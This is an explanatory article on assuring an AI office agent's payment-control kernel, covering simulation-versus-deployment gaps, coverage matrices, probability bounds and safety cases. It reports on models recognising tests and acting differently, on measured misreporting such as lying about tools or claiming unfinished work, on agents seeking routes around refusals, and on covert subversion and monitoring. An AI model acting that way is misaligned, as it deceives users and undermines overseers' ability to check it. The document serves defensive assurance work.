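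To detect the difference, the firm can compare simulated and real requests by tool, amount, time since the previous request and the rule that decided the case. It should then look for real requests that the generator could not have produced.

### An attacker who can do more than the test assumed

In simulation, the firm may test every new build with the same list of hostile invoices. A real attacker can change the next invoice after each refusal, especially if the agent's emails reveal the reason for the refusal. The rate of blocked attacks measured in simulation may therefore be far higher than the rate in deployment. Evidence for C3 to C6 from a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness.

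A proof covers every attacker its assumptions allow, but the proof of C5 does not cover an attacker who can write to the approval store. Similarly, the campaign on ARYA Labs' replica did not cover an attacker with the operator's signing key.

The difference between simulated and real attackers is the hardest to measure because the firm cannot sample future attackers. But it can list what the simulated attacker could read, change and repeat, then check whether anyone outside the trusted group can do more on the live system. It can also hire new testers without showing them the earlier list of attacks. If most of their successful attacks are not on that list, the firm has little reason to trust the earlier blocking rate.

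### An agent that recognises a test

The office agent might realize it is being tested if its simulated bank is called "Example Bank" and every balance is a round number. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The agent may then behave more carefully than usual, or less carefully because it believes its actions have no real consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about which kind it was reading. Each record's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. The researchers then calculated AUROC, which measures how often a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model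 scored highest.

These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, not whether it would think of the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues also warn that the question may influence the answer and that a model may answer dishonestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reads the model's internal activity instead of asking. In all six models studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. However, the classifier might detect a difference in wording that does not affect the model's behaviour.

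A model can recognise a test from its surroundings or from the task. To separate the two, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reran real coding tasks from their own institute in a simulated environment. When models compared the simulated sessions with the real ones, the best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tasks that offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research were easier to recognise as tests, even in the same environment.

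A task that makes the model suspect a test is less of a problem if the same task also occurs in deployment, because it should raise the same suspicion there. For example, an invoice with a hidden instruction may look like a test in both the firm's simulator and its real mailbox. A bank called "Example Bank" appears only in the simulator, so the firm should remove that cue first. The firm can then mix simulated and real sessions and ask the model to tell them apart.

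The kernel's verdicts do not depend on what the agent suspects, so the proofs of C1 and C2 are unaffected. The results that may not hold in deployment are those that depend on the agent's choices, such as how often it proposes a harmful payment or whether it looks for another route after a refusal, which bears on C4. Testers who only want to examine the kernel can use a scripted agent, which cannot suspect that it is being tested.

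### Two versions under one name

The installed system may be configured differently from the simulated one. For example, if the simulated gateway waits five seconds for the kernel to reply and the installed one waits thirty, a reply that arrives after ten seconds is too late in simulation but valid in deployment. The simulation may also have used the rules from March while the installed system uses those from April.

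A change of version can undermine any of the seven claims, and can invalidate even a proof of C1 or C2 if it affects the code or conditions the proof covers. It is also one of the easiest differences to detect, because the firm can compare the builds, rules and settings recorded for simulation and deployment. Changes to the language model are harder to detect because the model's name may not identify the revision. Repeating a fixed set of prompts every week can reveal a large change, but a small one may be lost in the model's normal variation.

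### OpenAI's simulated deployments

A developer can reduce several of these differences by building the simulation from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation after a message from the user. The new model being tested wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deceptive statements. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same checks to its real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

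They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest release, GPT-5.4, they fixed their final predictions after its release but before looking at the production results. Some of those predictions were close and others were badly wrong:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model in production | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
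|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have completed work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last prediction was too low by a factor of 21. Across three releases, predictions generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

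The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods, one of which used OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Where a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods gave a prediction, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation also estimated the rate more accurately in six of nine categories, but the researchers corrected this comparison after seeing the results and do not treat it as confirmatory.

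The second alternative was to assume that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better than this in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was most useful where behaviour changed substantially, doing better in 8 of 11 such categories.

Williams and colleagues separated two causes of error: the simulated environment and the change in workload. They first ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its real replies. The model and workload were the same, so any difference pointed to the environment. To isolate the effect of the workload, they compared the model's simulated replies on old conversations with those on new ones. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers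 suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

The simulation also gave the model fewer signs that it was being tested than traditional evaluations did. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete records, it labelled at least 98.9% of each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but 5.38% of production conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. The rates at which the model reasoned about being in a test, or about how people would check its work, were also within a factor of 2.6 of their production rates.

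That comparison used GPT-5.2 to continue conversations from its own deployment. In a forecast made before release, a new model would continue conversations that an older one began. Li and colleagues found that whether a conversation looked like a test depended partly on which model had written it, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. The awareness result may therefore be more favourable than a forecast made before release would achieve.

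The OpenAI team ran a separate experiment for agents that use tools, based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A language model simulated the tools. A judge compared real and simulated continuations side by side, and at first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, the program files as they were at the time, past replies from the tools, and read-only access to network services. That rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator used the same model, so a different judge might detect differences that this one missed.

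The office firm could use the method before changing its language model. It would cut recorded sessions just before the agent made a proposal, let the new model continue, and send the result to the kernel with an imitation bank attached. This would estimate how many refusals to expect and which rules would cause them. The firm could first run the current agent through the same simulator to measure how much error comes from the simulator.

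The study's figures do not apply to the kernel because they describe a model. A forecast within a factor of two is useful for a misbehaviour that occurs 200 times in 100,000 replies, but it cannot establish C1, the claim that an unpermitted action never runs. The study also did not test for routes around a control, and its main forecasts covered only the model's next reply, so they cannot show what an agent does after a refusal. Those forecasts excluded conversations with file attachments and use by companies, both of which are part of how the office agent works. Ordinary traffic also contains too few rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

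### Running the same cases in both settings

The office firm can measure how well its simulator matches the live system by running the same cases in both. Each case is a request and the complete state of the records when the request arrives. The firm loads each case into both systems and notes whether a payment reaches the bank. On the live system, it uses €1 payments to an account it owns and scales the limits down to match.

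Suppose the firm runs 200 cases and the outcomes differ in six. The mismatch rate is $6/200 = 3\%$, but another 200 cases might give a different number. The exact 95% interval runs from the rate $L$ at which six or more mismatches would have a 2.5% chance, to the rate $U$ at which six or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{200}\binom{200}{k}L^k(1-L)^{200-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{200}{k}U^k(1-U)^{200-k} = 0.025.$$

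The firm can claim that, for cases drawn in the same way and with both versions unchanged, the simulator and the live system probably disagree in about 1.1% to 6.4% of cases. Their agreement in the other 97% doesn't show that the live system was right, because both could make the same mistake.

The interval also limits what a much larger simulation can support. If the live system fails on a case, then either the simulated system fails on it too or the two disagree. With $D$ as the mismatch rate,

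$$F_{\text{live}} \leq F_{\text{sim}} + D.$$

If 3,000 simulated cases produce no failures, the upper bound on $F_{\text{sim}}$ is about 0.1%. Adding 6.4% for the mismatches gives a bound of 6.5% on the live failure rate, with at least 92.5% confidence that both bounds hold. Simulating three million cases would lower the live bound only to 6.4%. To lower it further, the firm has to find out why the six cases differed, repair the simulator and run a fresh set of pairs. It cannot reuse the old 200 pairs as evidence, because it will have adjusted the simulator to fit them.

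The choice of cases matters as much as their number. If all 200 were approved invoices within the limit, a gateway that failed open would match the simulator every time, because both would make the payment. The firm therefore needs cases that the kernel should refuse, and cases in which a tester interrupts or corrupts the kernel's reply. Suppose it included 60 of each, and all six mismatches involved faults:

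| Kind of case | Cases | Mismatches | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that should go through | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 4.5% |
| Requests the kernel should refuse | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Faults in the kernel's reply | 60 | 6 | 10% | 3.8% to 20.5% |

The 3% now describes the firm's chosen mixture of requests, not its daily traffic. The simulator is wrong about one in ten requests affected by faults. If faults affect one live request in a thousand, these mismatches would change only about one outcome in 10,000. But C3 is specifically about requests affected by faults, so a simulator with that error rate is poor evidence for it.

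For a rate that the firm wants to estimate, such as how often it wrongly refuses a legitimate invoice, paired cases can correct the simulator's error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, did this for robots. Let $Y_i$ be the real outcome of paired case $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated outcome, with $n$ pairs and $N$ additional simulations. The estimate is

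$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - S_i).$$

Suppose the simulated office system wrongly refuses 2% of 10,000 legitimate invoices. The live and simulated systems then each process the same 200 further legitimate invoices, chosen at random. The live system wrongly refuses seven and the simulated one four. Adding the difference, $3/200 = 1.5\%$, to the simulated rate of 2% gives an estimated live rate of 3.5%.

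The method also gives a confidence interval, as long as the pairs are a random sample of the same cases. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the method to delicate robot tasks and assigns about nine-tenths of the permitted error to the correction. In experiments by Badithela and colleagues, adding simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for similar precision by 20% to 25%, but there was no reduction when the simulator matched reality too poorly.

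## Building and reading the coverage matrix

The firm now has three proofs, two sets of simulation results, a log from a live trial and a record of failed connection attempts. Each depends on different conditions, and the owner wants to know which of the seven claims are safe to rely on. A coverage matrix lists the claims in rows and the proofs and experiments in columns. Each cell records what one piece of evidence contributes to one claim.

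### Filling in the cells

A useful cell has five entries: the object examined, the setting, the version, the result and the assumptions. For the simulated faults and C3, they might be:

- Object: the gateway, connected to the kernel
- Setting: one test computer, with a script for the agent and an imitation bank
- Version: build 13
- Result: no payment under any of the five faults, and one payment in the run without a fault
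- Assumptions: the imitation bank lists every payment it receives, and real failures resemble the five staged ones

Apart from the result, these entries barely vary within a column, so the firm can write them once per column. Suppose the firm has just finished a three-month shadow trial, a clerk still makes the payments, and build 14 is installed.

| Column | Object and setting | Build | Assumptions |
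|---|---|---|---|
| Solver proof | A formula for the payment decision | 14 | The program matches the formula, and the records are accurate |
| Induction | A model of the approval store | 14 | Checking and marking are one step, nobody resets a mark, and the gateway pays once per permit |
| Design check | A model of the two-person service, with three managers and one payment | None | Programmers will build the service as designed |
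| Simulated requests | The kernel, gateway and approval store, with a scripted agent and an imitation bank | 14 | The imitation bank lists every payment, and requests arrive one at a time |
| Simulated faults | The same parts, with faults in the kernel's reply and the stop switch turned on at different moments | 13 | As above, and real failures resemble the staged ones |
| Shadow trial | The kernel's verdicts on 1,800 real payment proposals | 14 | The log is complete, and the clerk's decisions are sound |
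| Connection tests | The installed machine, from the agent's own account | 14 | The tester's list of destinations is complete, and the network has not changed since |
| Speed test | The kernel on a test computer | 12 | The test computer is about as fast as the installed one |

The matrix then needs only the results:

| Claim | Solver proof | Induction | Design check | Simulated requests | Simulated faults | Shadow trial | Connection tests | Speed test |
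|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: permitted actions only | Proved | | | 70 cases blocked and 2 paid, as intended | | No wrong permit found | | |
| C2: forbidding rules win | Proved | | | | | Rule never decided a case | | |
| C3: fail-closed | | | | No payment in 48 cases | No payment under five faults | | | |
| C4: complete mediation | | | | | | | All attempts failed | |
| C5: one use per approval | | Proved | | No payment in 18 cases | | | | |
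| C6: stop switch | | | | No payment in 36 cases | Unsent payment held | | | |
| C7: two approvers | | | No violation in 12 states | | | | | |

Of the 72 combinations of approval, total, switch and kernel, 48 have a broken kernel, 18 have a used approval and 36 have the switch on. Many combinations belong to more than one of these groups.

### Reading the rows and columns

C7's only filled cell concerns a model of a service that nobody has built. Until somebody builds the service, the clerk should keep making the large payments.

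C4 has one live test and no proof. It is hard to see what a proof could cover, since the claim depends on every program, password and network connection on the installed machine. The proofs of C1 and C2 apply only to actions that reach the kernel, so the firm should note beside those two rows that they depend on C4.

C2 has less evidence than its row suggests, because the shadow trial included no payments to recently changed accounts. The only evidence is the proof, which covers a formula and not the installed program. The firm can fill this gap in an afternoon by sending a few simulated payments to recently changed accounts.

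The fault tests for C3 used build 13, but the installed system is build 14. If build 14 lengthened the gateway's wait for the kernel, the test of late replies no longer describes that system. The firm had also decided to start the shadow trial only after the same build had passed the simulation tests, and the build numbers show that it did not follow this rule. If it has run the 200 paired cases, it should note beside both simulated results that the simulator disagreed with the live system in six of the 60 cases with faults.

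Reading down the columns also shows that the speed test supports none of the seven claims. It may still be worth running, but it should not count as safety evidence. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* includes a similar experiment. With 20 requests in progress at once, the Rust kernel answered 99% of requests within 496.9 milliseconds and the Python kernel within 920.0. This was reasonable to check before replacing the Python kernel, but it doesn't show whether an agent can get around the Rust one.

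Four claims rely on the column of simulated requests. If the simulated bank sometimes fails to list a payment, the evidence in all four rows weakens.

All the evidence for C1 comes from payments, but the agent also reads files and sends mail, and that gap isn't visible in this layout. The firm should split the C1 row into one row for each tool, which would leave the file and mail rows empty.

### A correct gate that three services never called

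Microsoft found a gap of this kind in a demonstration agent for bank support. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes two open-source tools. ASSERT turns a written requirement into test conversations and runs them against an agent, and Agent Control Specification (ACS) applies rules to the agent's tool calls. The requirement for the bank agent was that nobody may read or change the data of a customer in a sensitive risk category without verified authorisation.

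The agent already had a gate that enforced this for deposit accounts. The gate ran on the server, always gave the same answer to the same request, and had passed its tests. It covered new deposit accounts automatically. But developers later added services for loans, brokerage accounts and client records that never called the gate. More tests of the gate, or a proof that its decisions were correct, would not have exposed the problem.

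ASSERT found the problem because it generated conversations from the general requirement, covering all four kinds of record, and logged the order of the agent's tool calls. Logging the order matters because an agent that reads a record before checking authorisation can give the same final answer as one that checks first.

Microsoft then compared three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts, which it fixed in advance:

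| Version | Broke the authorisation rule | Wrongly handled permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8% | 0% |
| Agent with a defensive instruction in its prompt | 6% | 0% |
| Agent with an ACS rule | 0% | 0% |

On 72 prompts, 8% is about six failures and 6% is about four, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the defensive instruction helped. Even if the prompts were a random sample of real requests, zero failures in 72 would by itself be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 4%. The better reason to trust the ACS rule is that it looks up a customer's risk category in a field that all four services supply, so a persuasive message cannot change the result.

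The new rule also has coverage limits. In the part Microsoft printed, a record without a risk category counts as "standard", so this check lets it through. The check on reading also applies only to tools in a named set. If a fifth service's records had no risk category, or if nobody added its tool to the set, the rule could miss it, much as the old gate missed loans, unless another part of the policy caught it. A matrix with a row for each service would remind the developers to test the fifth one.

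A second comparison involved customers who claimed an authority they could not prove. No field distinguishes such a request from a legitimate one, so the ACS control was a classifier, a model that judges the text. Microsoft ran 120 new cases against the original agent, a version with a stricter prompt and a version with the classifier. Both changes reduced the observed violations to zero. The stricter prompt wrongly handled 47% of permitted requests, compared with 27% for both the classifier and the original agent. A matrix that recorded only violations would have scored the two changes equally, so the office firm's list of jobs that must succeed needs its own rows.

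All the test cases were synthetic, and Microsoft presents the figures to illustrate the method, not to estimate how often such failures occur in banks.

### How established standards trace tests to claims

Engineers in older fields have had to decide when a set of tests is complete enough, and three of their schemes reveal different gaps.

The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria treats test coverage and depth separately. Coverage concerns the interfaces through which users and programs reach a product's security functions. At the second of seven assurance levels, developers must show which tests correspond to which interfaces. From the third level, they must show that the tests reach every interface, and at the top two levels, that the tests exercise each interface completely. Depth concerns the product's internal parts. Levels three and four require tests of the main subsystems, levels five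 and six require tests of the smaller modules, and level seven requires tests against the implementation.

For the office kernel, full coverage would mean testing every kind of message it accepts. That would still leave C4 open, because a route around the kernel is not one of the kernel's interfaces. The Common Criteria cover bypasses in separate requirements. From the second assurance level up, the developer must explain in a security architecture description why nobody can bypass the product's security functions, and evaluators look for weaknesses in the product.

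NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook*, revised in 2016, includes a requirements verification matrix with one row for each "shall" statement. Each row lists the success criteria, the method (analysis, inspection, demonstration or test), where and in which phase the work is done, the organisation responsible and the result. The office firm could borrow the column for success criteria. If it writes down before the shadow trial that C2 needs at least 20 proposals for recently changed accounts, nobody can later count a trial with no such proposals as a pass. NASA's template has no column for assumptions, so the firm would have to add one.

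The aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace code and tests back to requirements. They then measure which parts of the code those tests run. Tests for less critical software must run every statement, while tests for the most critical software must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

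The faulty payment rule from the solver example shows why the stricter measure is useful. Its exception for known suppliers isn't in any written requirement. A tester working from the requirements might try an unknown supplier whose account changed yesterday, see a refusal and record a pass. If the whole rule is one line of code, that test runs every statement in it. Full coverage under the stricter measure requires two tests that differ only in whether the supplier is known and that give different verdicts. No requirement calls for such a pair, so the coverage results show a gap, and somebody has to ask why the condition is there.

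All these schemes help people find missing links. A person still has to judge whether an existing link is sound.

### Auditing a published mapping

One way to judge a link between a test and a claim is to imagine a system in which the claim is false and everything else works. If the test would still pass on that system, it does not support the claim.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* gives enough detail for an outsider to try this, which is to ARYA Labs' credit. The paper sets out four properties that a control over an agent needs. It lists its robustness tests by type of attack and states which tests "substantiate" which property. Here is the mapping, with an imagined faulty system for each property:

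| Property | Tests the paper assigns to it | A faulty system that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Process separation: the kernel runs apart from the agent, which cannot alter it | Requests with no key or the wrong key fail, and only a valid worker key gets through | The kernel shares the agent's process and checks keys correctly, but the agent can overwrite its rules |
| Only path: every consequential action passes through the kernel first | The same tests of roles and keys | The kernel checks keys correctly, but the agent has a second connection to the bank |
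| Fail-closed, for single requests and for the whole system | The client refuses after a server error, a timeout, an unreachable kernel or a forged signature | The client refuses correctly, but the agent starts up without a kernel |
| Signed evidence: every allowed action leaves an entry in an outside log | Forged, altered and expired tokens fail | The kernel rejects forgeries but sometimes allows an action without logging it |

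The problems in the first two rows are the most serious. All four tests of roles and keys send a request to the kernel and check its reply. They are evidence that a caller without a valid key cannot use the kernel, but they don't test whether the agent can change the kernel, and they cannot detect actions that bypass it. The paper's general account of the fail-closed and evidence tests is more accurate, since those tests do support part of each property.

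To test separation, someone would have to use the agent's own account to try to change the kernel's program file, memory and settings, or stop its process. Testing the only-path property requires something like the office firm's connection tests.

The paper's design, which puts the kernel in a separate process, and its build check for missing checkpoints are better evidence for both properties. An accurate matrix would cite them for separation and the only path, and leave the key-test cells empty.

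ARYA Labs also has a script that fails the build when it finds a "coverage gap", meaning an attack fixture written for Rust that has no counterpart for Python, or the reverse. This is a sensible check on the test sets, but it compares tests with each other and not with claims, so it would pass with this mapping unchanged.

### How a matrix can mislead

The same paper compares its kernel with five other systems in a table of ticks and crosses covering the four properties and machine-checked proof. Only the kernel has all five ticks. One tick stands for a proof about a function with twelve possible inputs, and another for the claim that no other path exists, which depends mainly on how the operator installs the product. A reader who sees only the ticks cannot tell these two kinds of evidence apart. Writing "proved" beside C2 and "all attempts failed" beside C4 in the office matrix takes a little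 more room but prevents this confusion.

Counting one experiment more than once can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The paper's list of robustness tests has a row for attackers who hold one stolen key, labelled "subset of above". The other rows add up to 48 tests, chosen to represent a collection of more than 80. Including the stolen-key row in the sum would count some tests twice. Similarly, the abstract mentions 6,240 authorisation round-trips and the 6,038 of those that the compiled kernel handled. The office firm could make this mistake with its simulated requests by reporting 48 successes for C3, 18 for C5 and 36 for C6 as 102 tests, when it ran only 72.

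Some claims go beyond the tests or proofs behind them. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* states that the proof settles whether the system fails closed under load. The proof shows only that the client decides correctly if its information about the kernel is right, and the same paragraph leaves open whether that information is right. To avoid this, the person who fills in a cell can write the narrowest claim the result supports, then compare it with the claim at the start of the row.

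Cells also go out of date, often without anyone noticing. A cell based on ARYA Labs' sampled check of its new kernel would have shown "no differences" until the daily replay found nine. For each column, the office firm can list the changes that invalidate its results. A new build would invalidate the results from simulated requests and faults, for example, and a new network connection would invalidate the connection tests. The firm should mark the affected cells as expired but keep the old results, because a later investigator may need to know what evidence it had in March.

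### Adding up the doubts

The owner eventually needs one answer drawn from many cells. Take the question of whether the installed system could make a payment that no manager approved. The argument that it cannot depends on five assumptions:

1. The written rules express what the firm wants.
2. The running kernel matches the proved formula.
3. The agent has no other route to the bank.
4. The approval store is accurate.
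5. The installed build and settings are the ones in the matrix.

Suppose that, after reading the evidence, the engineer puts a 2% doubt on each one. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum:

$$P(\text{at least one is false}) \leq 5 \times 2\% = 10\%.$$

Adding the doubts counts any case with two false assumptions twice, so the sum can be too high but never too low, whether or not the assumptions are independent.

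*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with combined guarantees for AI agents, gives the full range. If $p_i$ is the chance that assumption $i$ holds and there are $n$ of them, then

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \ \leq\ P(\text{all hold}) \ \leq\ \min_i p_i.$$

If five assumptions each have a 98% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is between 90% and 98%. If they are independent, it is $0.98^5$, or 90.4%, close to the bottom of the range. It is 98% if they always fail together, perhaps because one careless installation would break them all.

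The firm can sometimes get a firmer number by asking about the assumptions in order. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose this for agents with three layers of checks. Their example is a care robot that a caregiver sends to visit several rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions, the second checks whether each room is open to the robot at that moment, and the third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee is an assumption of the next, so the probabilities multiply:

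$$P(\text{all three hold}) = P(\Gamma_1)\,P(\Gamma_2 \mid \Gamma_1)\,P(\Gamma_3 \mid \Gamma_1, \Gamma_2).$$

This calculation is exact and doesn't assume that the guarantees are independent, but each later probability must be estimated from cases where the earlier guarantees held. Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem how to estimate such probabilities from records that depend on one another. The office firm would gain little, since the total doubt would fall only from at most 10% to 9.6% if the engineer's 2% doubts were all conditional in this way.

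The 10% is a limit on the chance that the argument has a hole, not the share of payments that will go wrong. An unknown route to the bank could exist for years without the agent ever using it. The figures are judgements, and different engineers would choose different ones, but the sum is still useful for deciding what to do next. If the doubt about other routes is really 20%, the total is 28%, and a perfect proof that the kernel matches its formula would lower it only to 26%, so the firm would do better to spend the week looking for routes.

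### Two barriers, one of which may be perfect

Each necessary assumption adds to the doubt. A second barrier should reduce it, because a bad payment must get past both. But as with the kernel and second checker discussed earlier, the firm cannot simply multiply the two miss rates.

Suppose the firm installs two filters, both language models that look for suspicious invoices, and each misses one bad invoice in 100. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same invoice once in 10,000. Now suppose that 2% of bad invoices are difficult, that each filter misses half of those, and that neither misses any others. Each filter still misses 1% overall. But even if the filters fail independently among the difficult invoices, both miss a quarter of them, which is one bad invoice in 200. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that when failures tend to occur together, assuming independence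 overstates the chance of at least one failure and understates the chance of a joint failure. A firm adds a second filter to prevent joint failures, so assuming independence dangerously overstates the protection it gives.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a legitimate way to multiply probabilities when one of two barriers, which they call channels, is very simple. Channel A is ordinary software, which presumably has faults, so we can claim only that it fails rarely. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail. In the office, A could be a filter and B the kernel.

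Let $p_A$ be the chance that the filter misses a randomly chosen bad payment, and $p_B$ the chance that the kernel has any flaw at all that could let a bad payment through. A flawless kernel never does so, and therefore

$$P(\text{both fail}) \ \leq\ P(\text{filter misses and kernel is flawed}) \ =\ p_A \times p_B.$$

If the filter misses one in 100 and the kernel has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the bound is one in 100,000.

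The multiplication works because $p_B$ is the probability that the kernel was built with a flaw, not the rate at which it fails on individual payments, so it does not change with the difficulty of an invoice. Suppose 1,000 firms have the same kind of filter and kernels from the same development process, and one kernel is flawed. At the other 999 firms, no bad payment gets past the kernel. In the worst case, the flawed kernel stops nothing, but the filter at that firm still misses only one bad payment in 100. Averaged over all the firms, one bad payment in 100,000 gets through.

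In this picture, most firms have a failure rate of zero, and one may have a rate as high as one in 100. The office firm doesn't know which kind it is. The figure of one in 100,000 is not the failure rate of any one of them.

Several conditions have to hold, and an access-control system can break most of them:

- Either barrier must be able to stop the payment alone. Littlewood and Rushby begin with systems in which either channel can bring about a safe state. If the filter only sends a warning that nobody reads, it is not a barrier.
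- Every payment must go through both barriers, which is C4 again.
- The filter's miss rate must apply to the payments that actually arrive. An attacker who keeps rewording an invoice until the filter accepts it can push $p_A$ close to 1, and the bound then returns to one in 1,000.
- The firm's doubts about the two barriers must not be connected.

The last condition is easy to overlook. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, treats it as the problem left open by simply multiplying $p_A$ and $p_B$. The firm never knows either probability exactly, and a reason to doubt one may be a reason to doubt the other. Suppose one hurried contractor built both barriers, so that where the kernel is flawed, the filter misses one bad payment in 10 instead of one in 100. The bound then rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

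A shared mistake is worse. Let $c$ be the chance that the firm's written policy contains an error that makes both barriers accept the same bad payments. If both are certain to fail in that case, the bound becomes

$$c + (1-c)\,p_A\,p_B.$$

With $c$ at one in 1,000, this is about one in 990, and nearly all the benefit of the second barrier is lost. The firm should therefore have different people write the filter's instructions and the kernel's rules, but it should still not expect $c$ to be zero.

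A figure like one in 1,000 would also be hard to justify. A proof is a reason to lower $p_B$, but it doesn't supply a number, and $p_B$ has to include the doubt about everything the proof assumes. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating experience of similar earlier systems as evidence. By the rule of three, though, the firm would need about 3,000 comparable kernels, all known to be free of flaws, to support one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Nothing like that record exists for agent kernels. Experience with verified software is also discouraging. Cedar's developers found 21 bugs by testing an engine whose model they had proved, although many were outside the decision itself. A figure of one in 20 might be easier to defend, and with the same filter it would give a bound of one in 2,000, which is still 20 times better than the filter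 alone.

### From the matrix to an assurance case

An assurance case gives the reasons why the seven claims together are enough, which even a complete matrix leaves out. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property in a particular use. When that property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries.

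*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the office firm, the objective might be that unapproved payments are rare enough for the owner to accept the loss. The argument would explain how C1 to C7 lead to that objective, which claims depend on C4 and why a fraudster who deceives a manager is a separate problem. The matrix is the evidence, and the scope would name the build, the tools and the size of payment that the case covers. If the firm has not built the two-person service, it can still make an honest case for payments that keep each payee's daily total at or below €5,000.

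The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* distinguishes several arguments for AI developers. For current models, it suggests arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause catastrophic harm. The developer of a more capable model would have to argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its abilities to cause such harm. An access-control system is one of these safeguards. The paper also warns that methods for writing safety cases were at an early stage.

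In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for training its models more safely. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, but only during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. They don't cover deployment. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its practical suggestions included repeatedly attacking its own sandboxes, storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and automatically pausing a training run when a monitor raises a serious alert.

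The list also asks for written dissents and approval by senior leaders. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed it but doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Part of the worry was that the guidelines rely on listing things. The same worry applies to any coverage matrix, because a danger that nobody listed has no row, and so no empty cell where a reader could notice the gap.

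By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company uses several layers of protection. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system controls once people are using the model for real work. Evidence about a sandbox therefore belongs to the training stage, and a matrix for such a company would need separate cells for each stage. The layers could also fail together, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound would apply only if one of them were simple enough to be possibly perfect. A physical break in the network is a plausible candidate, unlike a monitor that is itself a language model.

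Outside assessors will examine part of this evidence. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attack tests do not bring it out.
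- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These could be the rows of a matrix, and they depend on one another much as C1 depends on C4. A log of internal use that shows no attempts at subversion is good evidence for the third claim only if the fourth is true, because a monitor that cannot recognise subversion would produce the same log. Apollo plans to publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge.
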